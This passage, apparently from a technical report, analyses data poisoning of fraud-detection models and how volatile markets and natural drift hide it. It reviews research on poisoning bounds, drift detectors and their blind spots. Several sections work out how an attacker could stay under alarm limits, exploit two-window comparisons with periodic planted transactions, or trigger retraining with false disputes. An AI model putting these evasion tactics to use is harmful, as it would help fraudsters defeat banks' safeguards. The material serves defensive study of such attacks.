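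In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), Kloft and Laskov calculated how much effort such an attack requires. Their detector is simple enough to analyse exactly. It accepts any new point within a fixed distance (the radius) of the average of its past data (the centre). Each accepted point pulls the centre slightly towards itself. The attacker wants to move the centre until the detector accepts a point that was once far outside the radius.

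Suppose the detector starts with *n* points and never forgets any. As data accumulate, each new point has less influence than the last. Even if all new data come from the attacker, *i* planted points can move the centre by at most about

ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii.

With *n* = 1,000 points at the start, moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,700 planted points, and moving it by three takes about 19,000. If the detector instead forgets old data at the rate new data arrive, each planted point has the same influence, so *i* planted points move the centre by *i*/*n* radii, and moving it by three takes 3,000. Forgetting helps a fraud model keep up with genuine drift, but it also greatly reduces the number of planted points a long attack needs.

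Both results assume that honest data have stopped arriving. Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who supplies only a fraction *ν* of the new points. The planted points push the centre outwards, while the honest ones pull it back, and harder the further it has moved. Push and pull balance when the centre has moved by

*ν* / (1 − *ν*) radii,

and on average the attacker can get no further, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 1% of the data moves the centre by about a hundredth of a radius. To move it by a full radius, they need to supply half the data.

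The formula fits the earlier point that volume protects a large model better than it protects a single customer's record. An attacker who supplies 0.04% of a bank's transfers would have almost no effect on a bank-wide average. If the attacker planted a third of one customer's transfers, the limit for that customer's average rises to half a radius. A fraud classifier is more complicated than a centre and a radius, so these distances cannot be converted into euros. Still, the comparison gives another reason to suspect that the simulated thefts at the Italian bank depended heavily on the victims' profiles.

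Later work suggests that a defender may not see the damage building up. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), Pang, Yang and colleagues attacked image classifiers that learned from a stream of data. The manipulated data first made the model fragile without lowering its accuracy, and then a single update on a final poisoned batch made accuracy drop steeply. The attack requires adjusting the training data to the model's current state, which would be very hard for someone who can only send payments.

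Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues with a less capable attacker, who cannot see inside the model and adds a few harmful examples in each round of updating. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds and 0.73% after ten, then jumped to 30% by round fifteen. The data were artificial and had only two features, so these error rates are weak evidence about payments. The sudden jump is more worrying, because a team that extrapolated from the first ten rounds would have expected an error rate of around 1%. Zeng and colleagues list persistent manipulation across updates among the problems researchers still understand poorly.

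### The 5% figure, and why random errors are a poor guide

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to detect fraud on a dataset of one million insurance claims. Flipping 5% of the labels, chosen at random, cut recall from 88% to 47% and precision from 79% to 38%, and raised the false positive rate from 0.5% to 2.8%. Zeng and colleagues repeat the recall result.

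The figure is often repeated, but it is not very reliable. Kure and colleagues write in one place that they flipped 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, which would mean 50,000 changes across the dataset. In another they mention only fraud labels, which might mean one or two thousand. The reported results are also inconsistent. A recall of 47%, a precision of 38% and a false positive rate of 2.8% can all be true only if about 3.5% of the claims were fraudulent. In that case the model's accuracy would have been about 95%, but the paper reports 74.5%. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the paper.

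A fraud team would learn little about a deliberate attack even from a sound version of the experiment, because random errors fall everywhere and largely cancel out. Attackers can do more damage by choosing which labels to change. Biggio and colleagues compared random and chosen flips in 2011 and found that chosen ones could harm even models designed to resist bad data, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) presents an efficient way to find the most damaging flips and a method for detecting and correcting suspicious labels. In finance, Zeng and colleagues cite a 2022 study of trading models by Gallagher and colleagues, in which flipping a carefully selected 10% of the labels increased losses by more than 130%.

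All these attackers could rewrite labels directly, but a fraudster who relies on default labels can only get fraud labeled as legitimate, not the reverse. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar one-way attack on spam filters, where changing a small share of spam labels to "legitimate" clearly reduced detection.

The damage from wrong labels depends heavily on which transfers they affect and in which direction. The earlier example had 100 late transfers to new foreign accounts, 30 of them fraudulent. If someone randomly flips 5% of all labels at a bank with half a million transfers, 25,000 labels change. Among the 100 transfers, one or two frauds become "legitimate" and three or four honest transfers become "fraud", so the recorded fraud rate rises from 30% to about 32%. The 50 undisputed frauds in that example lowered it to 20% with only 50 wrong labels.

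## How a volatile market hides an attack

Customers' ordinary behaviour can change a firm's data far more from one day to the next than a few planted frauds would. To detect poisoning, the firm has to know how much its data change without it.

### Measuring ordinary drift

One way to measure drift is to test how easily a model can tell two days apart. Lucas, Portier and colleagues did this in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), using payments that Belgian cardholders made in shops between March and May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a random forest on 20,000 payments from each day, then had it identify the day of another 5,000 from each. If customers behaved alike on both days, the model could only guess and would score about 0. A model that got every payment right would score 1, and one that got 4,000 of each day's 5,000 right would score 0.6.

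The 92 days fell into four groups that match the Belgian calendar almost exactly: working days, Saturdays together with most Fridays, Sundays together with public holidays, and weekdays in school holidays. A fraud team that compares each Sunday with the previous Saturday will find drift every week. It should compare Sundays with earlier Sundays, and a school holiday with the same holiday a year before.

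The method uses no fraud labels, so it measures only virtual drift. A large difference between two days does not mean that the fraud model has become worse. When Lucas and colleagues gave a fraud model the type of day as an extra feature, its area under the precision-recall curve rose only from 0.199 to 0.204 on average, and it fell in two of the five test weeks. This measure summarises precision at every level of recall and has a maximum of 1.

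A firm also can't be sure that its baseline is free of attacks. If someone was already poisoning the data during the reference period, the firm will count the effect as normal. Months old enough for most disputes to have arrived are safer, although they will still contain frauds that nobody disputed.

### A dark market closes

In one well-documented case, the sudden closure of a dark market, an online marketplace for illegal goods, caused much larger drift. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) published a dataset of about 204,000 Bitcoin transactions from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The transactions are divided into 49 snapshots, taken about two weeks apart between January 2016 and October 2017. Elliptic labelled some 46,600 of the transactions as licit or illicit, depending on who sent the money. The dark market closed at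 snapshot 43.

*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) reports how several models performed on each snapshot after training on the first 34. The table shows the results for a graph neural network, which assesses each transaction together with those linked to it. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Snapshot | Illicit share of labelled transactions | Illicit transactions | Recall | F1 |
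|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 148 | 83% | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 180 | 58% | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 116 | 36% | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 18 | 6% | 0.016 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 112 | 4% | 0.027 |

The model was already getting worse before the market closed. Then, within about two weeks, the illicit share of transactions fell to a sixth of its previous level, and the model went from finding about 42 of 116 illicit transactions to one of 18.

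Maganti attributes the collapse to the falling illicit share. The model had learned from data in which 11.6% of labelled transactions were illicit, so its cut-off score no longer suited a market where less than 2% were. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the share was back at 11.8% by snapshot 49 and the model still found only four or five of the 112 illicit transactions. The new illicit transactions probably looked different from the old ones, which would be real drift.

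Maganti also measured how far the features in each snapshot were from those in the training data, and this distance hardly changed during the collapse. A monitor that compares the features of all transactions together might therefore have raised no alarm while the model was failing. Illicit transactions are a small minority, so they can change a lot without shifting the overall distribution much.

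Retraining did not solve the problem. Weber and colleagues refitted a random forest after every snapshot, generously assuming that the true labels were already available, but it still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions. *EvolveGCN* (2019) tested models that adapt from one snapshot to the next, and these also performed poorly from snapshot 43 onwards. One reason may be that there were so few illicit examples to learn from. Snapshots 43 to 47 contain only 64 labelled illicit transactions, compared with 3,462 in the first 34.

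In *GuiltyWalker* (2021), a random forest with the standard features never reached an F1 above 0.25 after the closure. Adding features that describe a transaction's links to known illicit transactions raised its F1 by 0.10 to 0.16 on average.

A shortage of fraud examples also makes poisoning easier, because each wrong label matters more. Snapshot 46 has only three labelled illicit transactions. If two of them had kept a default label of "legitimate", a model retrained on that snapshot would have had only one correctly labelled illicit transaction to learn from.

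### How far to trust the Elliptic figures

The scores from before the closure are probably too high. Šafář and colleagues found that many of the Elliptic features contain information from the future, such as totals over an address's whole history (discussed in Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026, *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*). These features also link training and test transactions that share an address, so a model can score well by recognising addresses it has seen before.

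Liang and colleagues removed such information from Elliptic++, a related dataset that classifies addresses instead of transactions, and used later addresses for testing than for training. The F1 score of a random forest fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and the model no longer did better than logistic regression.

This flaw may also explain part of the collapse. A model that recognises the addresses of a dark market will do well until the market closes and its addresses fall out of use. A model without this shortcut would have started with a lower score, which could not have fallen as far.

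Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, used the Elliptic data to estimate how much drift increases losses when a firm keeps its old cut-off score. They trained a logistic regression on ten snapshots at a time, chose the cut-off that would have minimised losses on those ten, and applied it to the next snapshot. When they set the loss from a missed illicit transaction at ten times that from a false alarm, the average loss was 51% higher than with the best cut-off chosen in hindsight. Adjusting the cut-off using the latest two to seven snapshots did not close the gap.

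Bhatt and Sharma blame the cut-off more than the model's accuracy, but their results suggest that accuracy suffered too. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.77 when they mixed all periods at random before testing, and 0.36 when they trained the model on earlier snapshots and tested it on later ones. The lower illicit share in the later snapshots explains some of the difference. A firm that tests its model on randomly mixed data will overestimate how well it will perform in live use, and could then mistake ordinary drift for an attack.

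### Card payments before and after 2020

In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) trained LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, to detect fraud in a major French bank's online card payments from 2018 and 2019. They tested it on other payments from those years and on payments from 2020 and 2021. Between the two tests, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.187 to 0.003 in one country and from 0.348 to 0.027 in another.

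Thimonier and colleagues point to the pandemic, which changed how people shop online. But the bank's data came in two datasets, one for each pair of years, so differences in how the bank prepared them may have contributed to the model's decline. The first test also appears to have mixed payments from the same period at random, which inflates a model's measured performance, as Bhatt and Sharma's results show. Because the study compares two-year blocks, it doesn't show how quickly the model declined in early 2020.

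Nobody retrained the model between the two periods, so a firm with continuous updating would presumably have seen a smaller drop in performance. Thimonier and colleagues also tested methods that learn only what legitimate payments look like and flag anything unusual. The scores of some changed much less, but they were low to begin with, so their stability is not a sign of robustness. ECOD's score, for example, fell from 0.004 to 0.0025 in the first country.

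### Sale days, price crashes and shopping agents

There seem to be few public measurements of how fraud models perform on sale days, during crypto price crashes or on purchases by AI shopping agents, but we can still work out some of what would change.

On a sale day, the share of purchases that are fraudulent can change even if the number of frauds does not. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes such changes in the volume of good and bad purchases as one source of drift. Suppose a shop normally has 10,000 purchases a day, 20 of them fraudulent, which is 0.2%. If purchases rise to 50,000 during a sale and frauds stay at 20, the share falls to 0.04%. If there were 100 frauds that day, five times the usual number, the share would still be only 0.2%. The shop should therefore monitor the number of frauds as well as their share.

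A crash in the price of bitcoin changes many features at once. If the price falls 20% in a day, the same amount of bitcoin is worth 20% less in euros, so any feature measured in euros shifts for every customer. People who have not traded for months may log in and move their entire balance, as a thief with a stolen password would.

AI shopping agents, which place orders on a customer's behalf, could cause lasting drift. Such an order may come from a data centre instead of the customer's phone, and an agent may fill in a payment form faster than any person could. A model trained on earlier data may have learned to treat both as signs of an automated attack. As more customers use agents, the firm has to teach its model to accept these orders, which also helps fraudsters who use automated software.

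### Wider alarm limits

Volatility hides poisoning most directly by widening the range of values that won't trigger a firm's alarms. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transactions a week and raises an alarm when the share going to new recipients is more than three standard deviations above average. If the standard deviation in calm weeks is 0.1 percentage points, or 100 transactions, an attacker can add up to 300 in an otherwise average week without setting off the alarm. If volatility raises the standard deviation to 0.5 points, the attacker can add up to 1,500.

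Paladini and colleagues simulated far less poisoning, at 0.01% to 0.04% of all transfers. At that rate, an attacker would plant only 10 to 40 of the bank's 100,000 transfers, or 30 to 120 at the higher rate during the attack itself. A bank-wide alarm would miss all of these even in calm weeks, so volatility doesn't affect whether it detects them.

Volatility matters much more when the bank monitors a small segment. Suppose there are normally 100 late transfers to new foreign accounts a week, with a standard deviation of 10, which is about what chance alone would produce. The table shows what happens if an attacker plants 40 more.

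| Monitor | Extra transactions needed for an alarm | Does the alarm catch 40? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bank, calm weeks | More than 300 | No |
| Whole bank, volatile weeks | More than 1,500 | No |
| Small segment, calm weeks (standard deviation 10) | More than 30 | Yes |
| Small segment, volatile weeks (standard deviation 25) | More than 75 | No |

The limits can also stay wide after the market has calmed down. If the bank calculates the standard deviation from the last 12 weeks, and two of those weeks were volatile, it will get about 0.22 points instead of 0.1. The bank-wide alarm will then miss up to about 670 extra transactions until the two volatile weeks drop out of the calculation, so an attacker can still act after the volatile period ends.

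### How people respond to volatility

Staff learn to discount alarms in a volatile market, and they are usually right to do so. Suppose a firm faces one real attack a year and its monitoring system detects it. If a calm year brings four false alarms, one alarm in five is real, but if a volatile year brings 49, only one in 50 is. A team that spends a day investigating each alarm will soon look for a quicker way to dismiss them, and market movement can plausibly explain nearly every one.

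Firms also update their models faster when the market changes. Thimonier and colleagues recommend retraining whenever there are signs of drift, which is sensible given how far their own model's performance fell. But if a firm shortens its training window from 12 weeks to four, each planted transaction makes up three times as large a share of the training data, although it also drops out sooner. The dark market case suggests that a firm could take this extra risk for little benefit, since even retraining on true labels after every snapshot did not restore performance.

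Finally, volatility produces more alerts than investigators can handle, which lengthens the label delay. Lucas and colleagues put the normal delay from investigations at about a week. If a team can check 100 cards a day and alerts rise to 150, then after 20 working days 1,000 cards are waiting, which adds two weeks to the delay. A fraud that joins the queue at that point gets its correct label after about three weeks. If the firm labels undisputed payments "legitimate" by default after 15 days, that fraud spends about six days in the training data with the wrong label, and a firm that updates daily trains six versions of its model on it. Before the backlog, investigators would have finished well within the 15 days.

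Volatility also creates difficulties for an attacker. A surrogate model built from old data may no longer resemble the bank's model, and a carefully built account history may lose its value when everyone's habits change. Lunghi and colleagues describe research on a related problem, in which attackers working on live data must decide immediately whether to act and can't reverse the decision. However, the attackers in Paladini and colleagues' study did well with surrogates trained on transfers that were about two years old. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same poisoning attack in calm and volatile markets, so it is unclear how much volatility helps attackers in practice.

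### When poisoning looks exactly like drift

Even with better statistics, a defender cannot always tell an attack from drift. Hu and Duan (2026) prove this in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* for a common type of continual learning, in which a model learns from one batch of data after another. Each update finds weights that fit the new batch but stay close to the previous weights. The defender chooses a setting called the regularizer, which determines how close they stay, and the attacker alters some of the batches.

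Hu and Duan classify attacks by how often they occur, how strong they are and whether they push the data in one direction. A frequent attack affects a fixed proportion of all batches, while a rare one affects a fixed number, no matter how long learning continues. The strength of an unbounded attack grows at least in proportion to the number of batches. An attack without a direction adds only noise that averages to zero.

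| Frequency | Strength | Direction | Can the model still learn the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Pushes one way | No guarantee is possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either kind | No guarantee is possible |
| Rare | Unbounded | Either kind | Yes, if the firm checks each batch against the one before |
| Frequent | Bounded | Only noise | Yes, and faster with a specially chosen regularizer |

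The first row is the most relevant to fraud, because default labels push all the errors in the same direction and a patient fraudster adds more of these errors every week.

The proof uses a model that learns a single number. Its estimate after batch *t* is

*w*(*t*) = *c* · *w*(*t* − 1) + (1 − *c*) · *y*(*t*),

where *y*(*t*) is the value in the new batch and *c*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the old estimate. In the earlier example, 30% of late transfers to new foreign accounts were fraudulent, and 50 undisputed frauds lowered the recorded rate to 20%. Suppose an attacker does this every week. If *c* is 0.9, the model's estimate falls from 30% to 23.5% after ten weeks and 20.4% after thirty. With *c* at 0.99, it is still 27.4% after thirty weeks.

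The larger value makes the model slow to follow real changes in the fraud rate, even though it seems safer. If the real fraud rate had dropped to 20%, the second model would still estimate 27.4% after thirty weeks. The recorded rates are the same under the attack as under a real drop, so no choice of *c* can resist the attack and still follow the real change.

Hu and Duan put this in general terms. If the attacker shifts every batch by an amount Δ, the average error after *T* batches is

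Δ + (*c*₁ · *c*₂ · … · *c*ₜ) · (starting error − Δ),

with the product running over all *T* batches. If the product shrinks to zero, the model forgets its starting error but ends up wrong by Δ. If the product does not shrink to zero, part of the starting error remains forever, even without an attack.

The theorem shows that in some situations no regularizer can guarantee success, but not every persistent attack will succeed or do much harm. In the example, the lasting error is no larger than the attacker's shift. If the attacker can lower the recorded fraud rate by only half a point, the model's estimate ends up half a point too low. A firm can avoid this dilemma by using information the attacker cannot influence, such as a trusted sample whose labels it has checked independently.

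### Checking each batch against the last

To catch rare attacks, a firm could watch for unusually large changes in the model, but these can come from either a poisoned batch or a clean one that corrects damage from earlier batches. Hu and Duan's defence, task-to-task verification, combines the two latest updates to cancel out everything the model learned before them.

For the single-number model with a constant *c*, this works out as

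[*w*(*t*) − *w*(*t* − 1)] − *c* · [*w*(*t* − 1) − *w*(*t* − 2)] = (1 − *c*) · [*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1)].

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the two latest batches. If the score is much larger than its recent average, the system discards both updates, because the score doesn't show which batch was bad. It then restores the model from before those updates, so it has to keep the last few versions of the model.

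To test the method on image data, Hu and Duan divided the images into 100 batches and poisoned ten at random. The method detected every attack, both with a simple model on top of a pretrained network and with a network trained from scratch. With the simple model, accuracy remained "deceptively stable" during the attacks while the score showed clear peaks, so a firm that watched only accuracy could have missed the attacks.

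For a simplified linear model with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan also prove that the error shrinks to zero as clean batches accumulate. The part of their error bound that comes from the attack is proportional to *K*²/*T*, where *K* is the number of poisoned batches and *T* is the total number. If the attacker poisons twice as many batches, the system needs four times as many batches in total to keep that part of the bound the same.

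The simple formula also shows which attacks the method would miss. If the recorded fraud rate drops from 30% to 20% for one week, the score jumps, but if the rate stays at 20%, consecutive batches soon match again and the score returns to zero. An attacker who lowers the rate by half a percentage point a week may never produce a noticeable jump. Volatility also makes attacks harder to detect, because it raises the recent average that the system compares each score with. In the version with the formal guarantee, the alarm limit grows in proportion to the noise in the data.

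### What carries over to fraud models

Many fraud classifiers do not learn the way Hu and Duan assume. For example, a random forest refitted on a sliding window has no previous weights to stay close to. Amazon's FraudFox, which adjusts its weights after each labelled order, is a closer but still inexact match. Hu and Duan also assume an unusually powerful attacker, who knows the current model and, unlike a fraudster, can directly alter the data in each batch.

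The impossibility result probably carries over better than these differences suggest, because the central problem does not depend on the type of model. If an attacker produces the same records that an honest change would produce, a random forest trained on those records can't distinguish the two cases either. If every week in its sliding window shows a 20% fraud rate, the forest will learn a rate of 20%, whatever the true rate is.

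The positive result is harder to apply to fraud detection because it assumes that all clean batches come from the same distribution, with no natural drift. It also concerns the model's overall error, so a bank would have to run the check separately for each small segment, where the data are noisier.

Discarding two batches also does more harm when the market is really changing. If someone had run task-to-task verification on the Elliptic data, it might well have rejected the first snapshots after the dark market closed, and the model would have stayed fitted to illicit transactions from a market that no longer existed.

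## Choosing drift alarms and knowing what they miss

A drift detector can run alongside any classifier, whereas Hu and Duan's check works only for models that learn in a particular way. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, Khan and Sadaoui (2026) distinguish detectors that track the model's errors, and so need labels, from detectors that track the data and don't need labels.

### Counting the model's mistakes

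One of the oldest and most popular detectors is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed in 2004. It keeps a running error rate *p* over all *i* decisions so far and estimates how much that rate varies by chance:

*s* = √(*p* · (1 − *p*) / *i*)

As long as nothing changes, *p* + *s* should fall as decisions accumulate. DDM stores the values of *p* and *s* from the point where their sum was lowest, *p*(min) and *s*(min), and applies two limits:

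warning: *p* + *s* ≥ *p*(min) + 2 · *s*(min)

drift: *p* + *s* ≥ *p*(min) + 3 · *s*(min)

In 100,000 transactions, the classifier from the first section missed 60 of 200 frauds and wrongly flagged 360 legitimate transactions. The table shows how long DDM would take to react if the classifier began missing twice as many frauds and nothing else changed, assuming errors arrive at an even rate and the bank learns of every fraud.

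| | DDM on all decisions | DDM on frauds only |
|---|---|---|
| Errors so far | 420 of 100,000 | 60 of 200 |
| *p*(min) and *s*(min) | 0.42% and 0.02% | 30% and 3.2% |
| Drift limit for *p* + *s* | 0.481% | 39.7% |
| New error rate | 0.48% | 60% |
| Warning after | about 70,000 transactions | 26 frauds (13,000 transactions) |
| Drift after | more than a million transactions | 58 frauds (29,000 transactions) |

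When DDM counts all decisions, the extra missed frauds are hard to see among the false alarms. A fraud team should therefore track missed frauds and false alarms separately.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors rather than averaging over the model's whole history. If it can split the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different error rates, it signals drift and drops the older part. By the formula in Khan and Sadaoui, with a confidence parameter of 0.05, the error rates of two parts of 10,000 decisions each would have to differ by about 2.7 percentage points. A rise from 0.42% to 0.48% is far too small to trigger the alarm under that formula, although some software uses a tighter limit when errors are rare.

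Published comparisons of drift detectors are hard to apply to fraud because they mostly use balanced data, in which both classes are equally common. Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight balanced artificial datasets. On one, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 49% to 2%. Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 detectors, also on balanced data, with a window of 50 examples. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, nine in ten windows of that size would contain no fraud.

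### What late and missing labels do to these alarms

DDM assumes that the correct label arrives after every decision. If the bank handles 10,000 transactions a day, the 29,000 transactions in the table take about three days. With a label delay of a month, the alarm goes off around day 33, more than halfway through a two-month attack like the one Paladini and colleagues simulated.

Default labels are a worse problem because waiting longer doesn't correct them. Suppose an attacker adds 60 frauds that the classifier accepts and nobody disputes. The bank records them as legitimate transactions that the model judged correctly, so its count stays at 60 missed frauds out of 200, and neither version of DDM reacts.

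Investigators' feedback arrives within days, so an alarm based on it can react faster. But investigators mostly check high-scoring transactions, so this alarm can show that alerts have become less precise and will rarely show that more fraud is getting through.

### Comparing the transactions themselves

Credit scoring teams often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each of several groups. If *p* is a group's earlier share and *q* its recent share, then

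PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) · ln(*q* / *p*),

where the sum runs over all groups. Here is an invented example with transfer amounts.

| Transfer amount | Earlier share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €100 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| €100 to €500 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Over €500 | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.026 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. A firm that followed this rule would ignore a 50% rise in the share of large transfers.

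*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports Yurdakul and Naranjo's argument that the limit should depend on the sample size and the number of groups. For a whole bank with 100,000 transfers in each period and three groups, chance alone would rarely produce a PSI above about 0.0001, so the 0.026 in the example is clearly a real change and the rule of thumb is too lax. For a small segment with only 100 transfers in each period and ten groups, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.25 in roughly one comparison in five, so the rule would raise too many false alarms.

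The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not need groups. For every possible amount, it compares the share of transfers below that amount in the two periods, then takes the largest gap. In the example the gap is at least five percentage points, because the share below €100 fell from 50% to 45%. With *n* transfers in each period, the test signals drift if the gap exceeds

√(−ln(*α*/2) / *n*),

where *α* is the rate of false alarms the firm will accept. At 5%, the limit is 0.6 points for 100,000 transfers and 19 points for 100. Khan and Sadaoui give a version with ln(*α*), which would produce about twice as many false alarms as *α* suggests.

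Both PSI and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test normally look at one feature at a time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2025) that this misses changes in the correlation between features. Suppose half of a bank's transfers are large and half go to new recipients, but the large ones nearly always go to known recipients. If large transfers start going to new recipients and small ones to known recipients, both shares stay at 50%, so neither test detects the change.

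Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole transactions. It starts from a similarity score for every pair of transactions and computes

MMD² = average similarity within the earlier period + average similarity within the recent period − 2 · average similarity between the periods.

If nothing has changed, transactions from different periods are as similar as those from the same period, and the result is close to zero. The firm can estimate how large a value chance could produce by shuffling the transactions between the two periods many times and recalculating each time. This takes a lot of computing, because 10,000 transactions from each period make about 200 million pairs.

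MMD still detects small numbers of planted transactions poorly. If they make up 0.04% of the recent data, the distance between the two periods is only 1/2,500 of the distance between planted and ordinary transactions. The same dilution affects the method of Lucas and colleagues, who trained a model to tell which of two days a transaction came from. Khan and Sadaoui describe a similar alarm, the Discriminative Drift Detector, which signals drift when a classifier can separate old data from new.

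A firm can also monitor the fraud scores, for instance with a daily PSI. The scores are available at once, and they mostly reflect the features that matter to the model. But they can shift after an update even if customers behave as before. Monitoring them can also miss a fraud that the model has learned to accept, because it gets a low score, like thousands of honest payments.

None of these tests uses labels, so none can detect real drift that leaves the features unchanged. A team can use a feature-based alarm to decide where to look, but someone still has to find out whether the transactions were fraudulent.

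### When the alarm retrains the model

In some designs, an alarm triggers an update directly. ROSFD, the framework by Yelleti mentioned in the first section, trains an initial model on 30% of the data and then processes the rest in batches. A detector (DDM, ADWIN or a variant of DDM called EDDM) checks each batch. If it signals drift, the model trains on that batch before scoring it. Otherwise, the model scores the batch without training on it.

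Yelleti compared this with retraining whenever performance dropped. On credit card data, an adaptive random forest scored 0.769 with ADWIN and 0.737 without a drift detector. Yelleti calls this score AUC but calculates it as the average of recall and the share of legitimate transactions accepted.

The improvement is less convincing because the model has already seen the correct labels of any batch that set off an alarm. A detector that raises more alarms will therefore tend to score better, even if many of them are false. ADWIN caused frequent retraining, including more than 100 updates on a dataset of network attacks, where the score was 0.981, the same as without a detector. The initial training data were also a random sample of the whole dataset, so they probably included transactions from the same period as the later batches.

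ROSFD was not designed with attackers in mind. Its rule keeps quiet poisoning out of the model between alarms, because the model learns nothing from ordinary batches. But an attacker can make the model learn from a particular batch by adding enough unusual activity to set off the detector.

The original DDM gives attackers a similar opening. After an alarm, it trains a new model on only the examples that arrived between the warning and the drift signal. In the version that tracks frauds only, that would be about 16,000 transactions, including 32 frauds. If an attacker planted 200 of them, those would make up 1.25% of the new training data, compared with 0.04% of a set of half a million. Most disputes would not have arrived yet, so a bank that retrained at once would have to rely on default labels or a handful of checked cases.

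A small number of false disputes may be enough to set off such an alarm, because each false dispute of an accepted payment looks like a missed fraud. In the example, 21 in a row would raise *p* + *s* from 33.2% to 39.9%, enough to signal drift. Tracking only frauds makes the alarm far more sensitive to a real problem, but also easier to trigger with false disputes. This weakness matters much less if someone investigates the alarm before anyone changes the model.

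### Single poisoned records and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk proposed the first classification of poisoning attacks on data streams. They distinguish single corrupted records from a coherent group of false records that looks like a new pattern, which they call a false concept. Scattered corrupted records are unlikely to set off a drift alarm, but they can slow the model's response to a real change. A false concept can make the model adapt to a change that never happened. In a stream with few labels, it may also use up the budget for expert checks.

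Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real. The real ones came from areas such as particle physics, protein research and network security, and none concerned payments. To simulate single poisoned records, they gave wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5% to 25% of records. To simulate false concepts, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 records each.

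The false concepts did more damage, although they involved far fewer records. Even 100 groups amount to only 25,000 records, or 2.5% of a stream of one million, and most of the streams were longer. With enough false concepts, the classifier did worse than random guessing whichever standard detector it used, while single poisoned records caused a more gradual decline.

The two weakest detectors under poisoning were EDDM, which tracks the distance between errors, and ECDD, which gives recent errors more weight. In their clean tests, Khan and Sadaoui judged these same two the most reliable of the five detectors in their group, so a detector that follows natural drift well may not cope with an attack.

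Korycki and Krawczyk also built a more robust detector from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce the records it receives. If it reproduces new records less accurately than before, the data may have changed. The detector tracks the trend in these errors from batch to batch and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one.

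Two additions are meant to protect the detector itself from poisoned records. One limits how much extreme records can change the network's weights and helped most against single poisoned records. The other switches off inputs that appear corrupted and helped most against false concepts. The full detector did best on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack, including when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels.

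The size of its advantage is unclear because of a problem with the robustness measure. Korycki and Krawczyk define it as a relative loss:

(accuracy without an attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without an attack

By this definition, a lower number is better. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the loss is 0.5. But in the published tables, higher numbers count as better, and the new detector ranks first with the highest value in every row. Under the definition, those values would make it the worst of the six. The formula for averaging over the five attack levels doesn't match the tables either. As printed, it divides by five twice when all levels have equal weight, so its result can't exceed 0.2, yet the tables contain values up to 0.95.

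The tables may actually show the share of accuracy that each detector preserved, so their numbers are not reliable enough to use. The separate accuracy results still support the ranking, since the new detector's accuracy never dropped sharply, even with 25% of the labels wrong.

The attacks were also far larger than any in the bank simulation. Even the lowest rate of wrong labels, 5%, is more than 100 times the highest share of accepted frauds that Paladini and colleagues reported. The false concepts are more relevant, because a few hundred similar transactions could realistically appear in one part of a bank's data.

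Tests with poisoned data have not become standard since then. Khan and Sadaoui's 2026 comparison of 15 detectors does not include the robust detector and describes no poisoning in its test data. Other researchers have looked more closely at what particular kinds of detector miss.

### Patterns that two windows cannot show

Most drift detectors compare data from two time windows. Hinder and colleagues proved that such a detector cannot detect some drifts, no matter how good its statistical test is. The test compares only the average distribution in each window, so it misses any change that affects both averages equally.

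Suppose a firm compares the last seven days with the seven days before, and an attacker plants 70 transactions every Monday. Any seven consecutive days include exactly one Monday, so both windows contain 70 planted transactions and the detector finds no difference. The exception is the first week of the attack, when only the recent window contains planted transactions. If the firm misses that change or starts monitoring later, this comparison won't reveal the attack unless the pattern changes.

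The blind spot depends on how the firm chooses the windows:

| What the firm compares | What it cannot see |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring windows of equal length | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| A recent window with a fixed early period | A pattern that repeats once per window length and has the same average as the early period |
| A recent window with all earlier data | Changes during the initial period, if the data then stay constant at that period's average |

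The last row includes an attack that was already under way when the firm collected its baseline. Firms that update their comparison only once a day can also miss changes that cancel out within the day, such as an hour of unusual transfers offset by transfers during the rest of the day.

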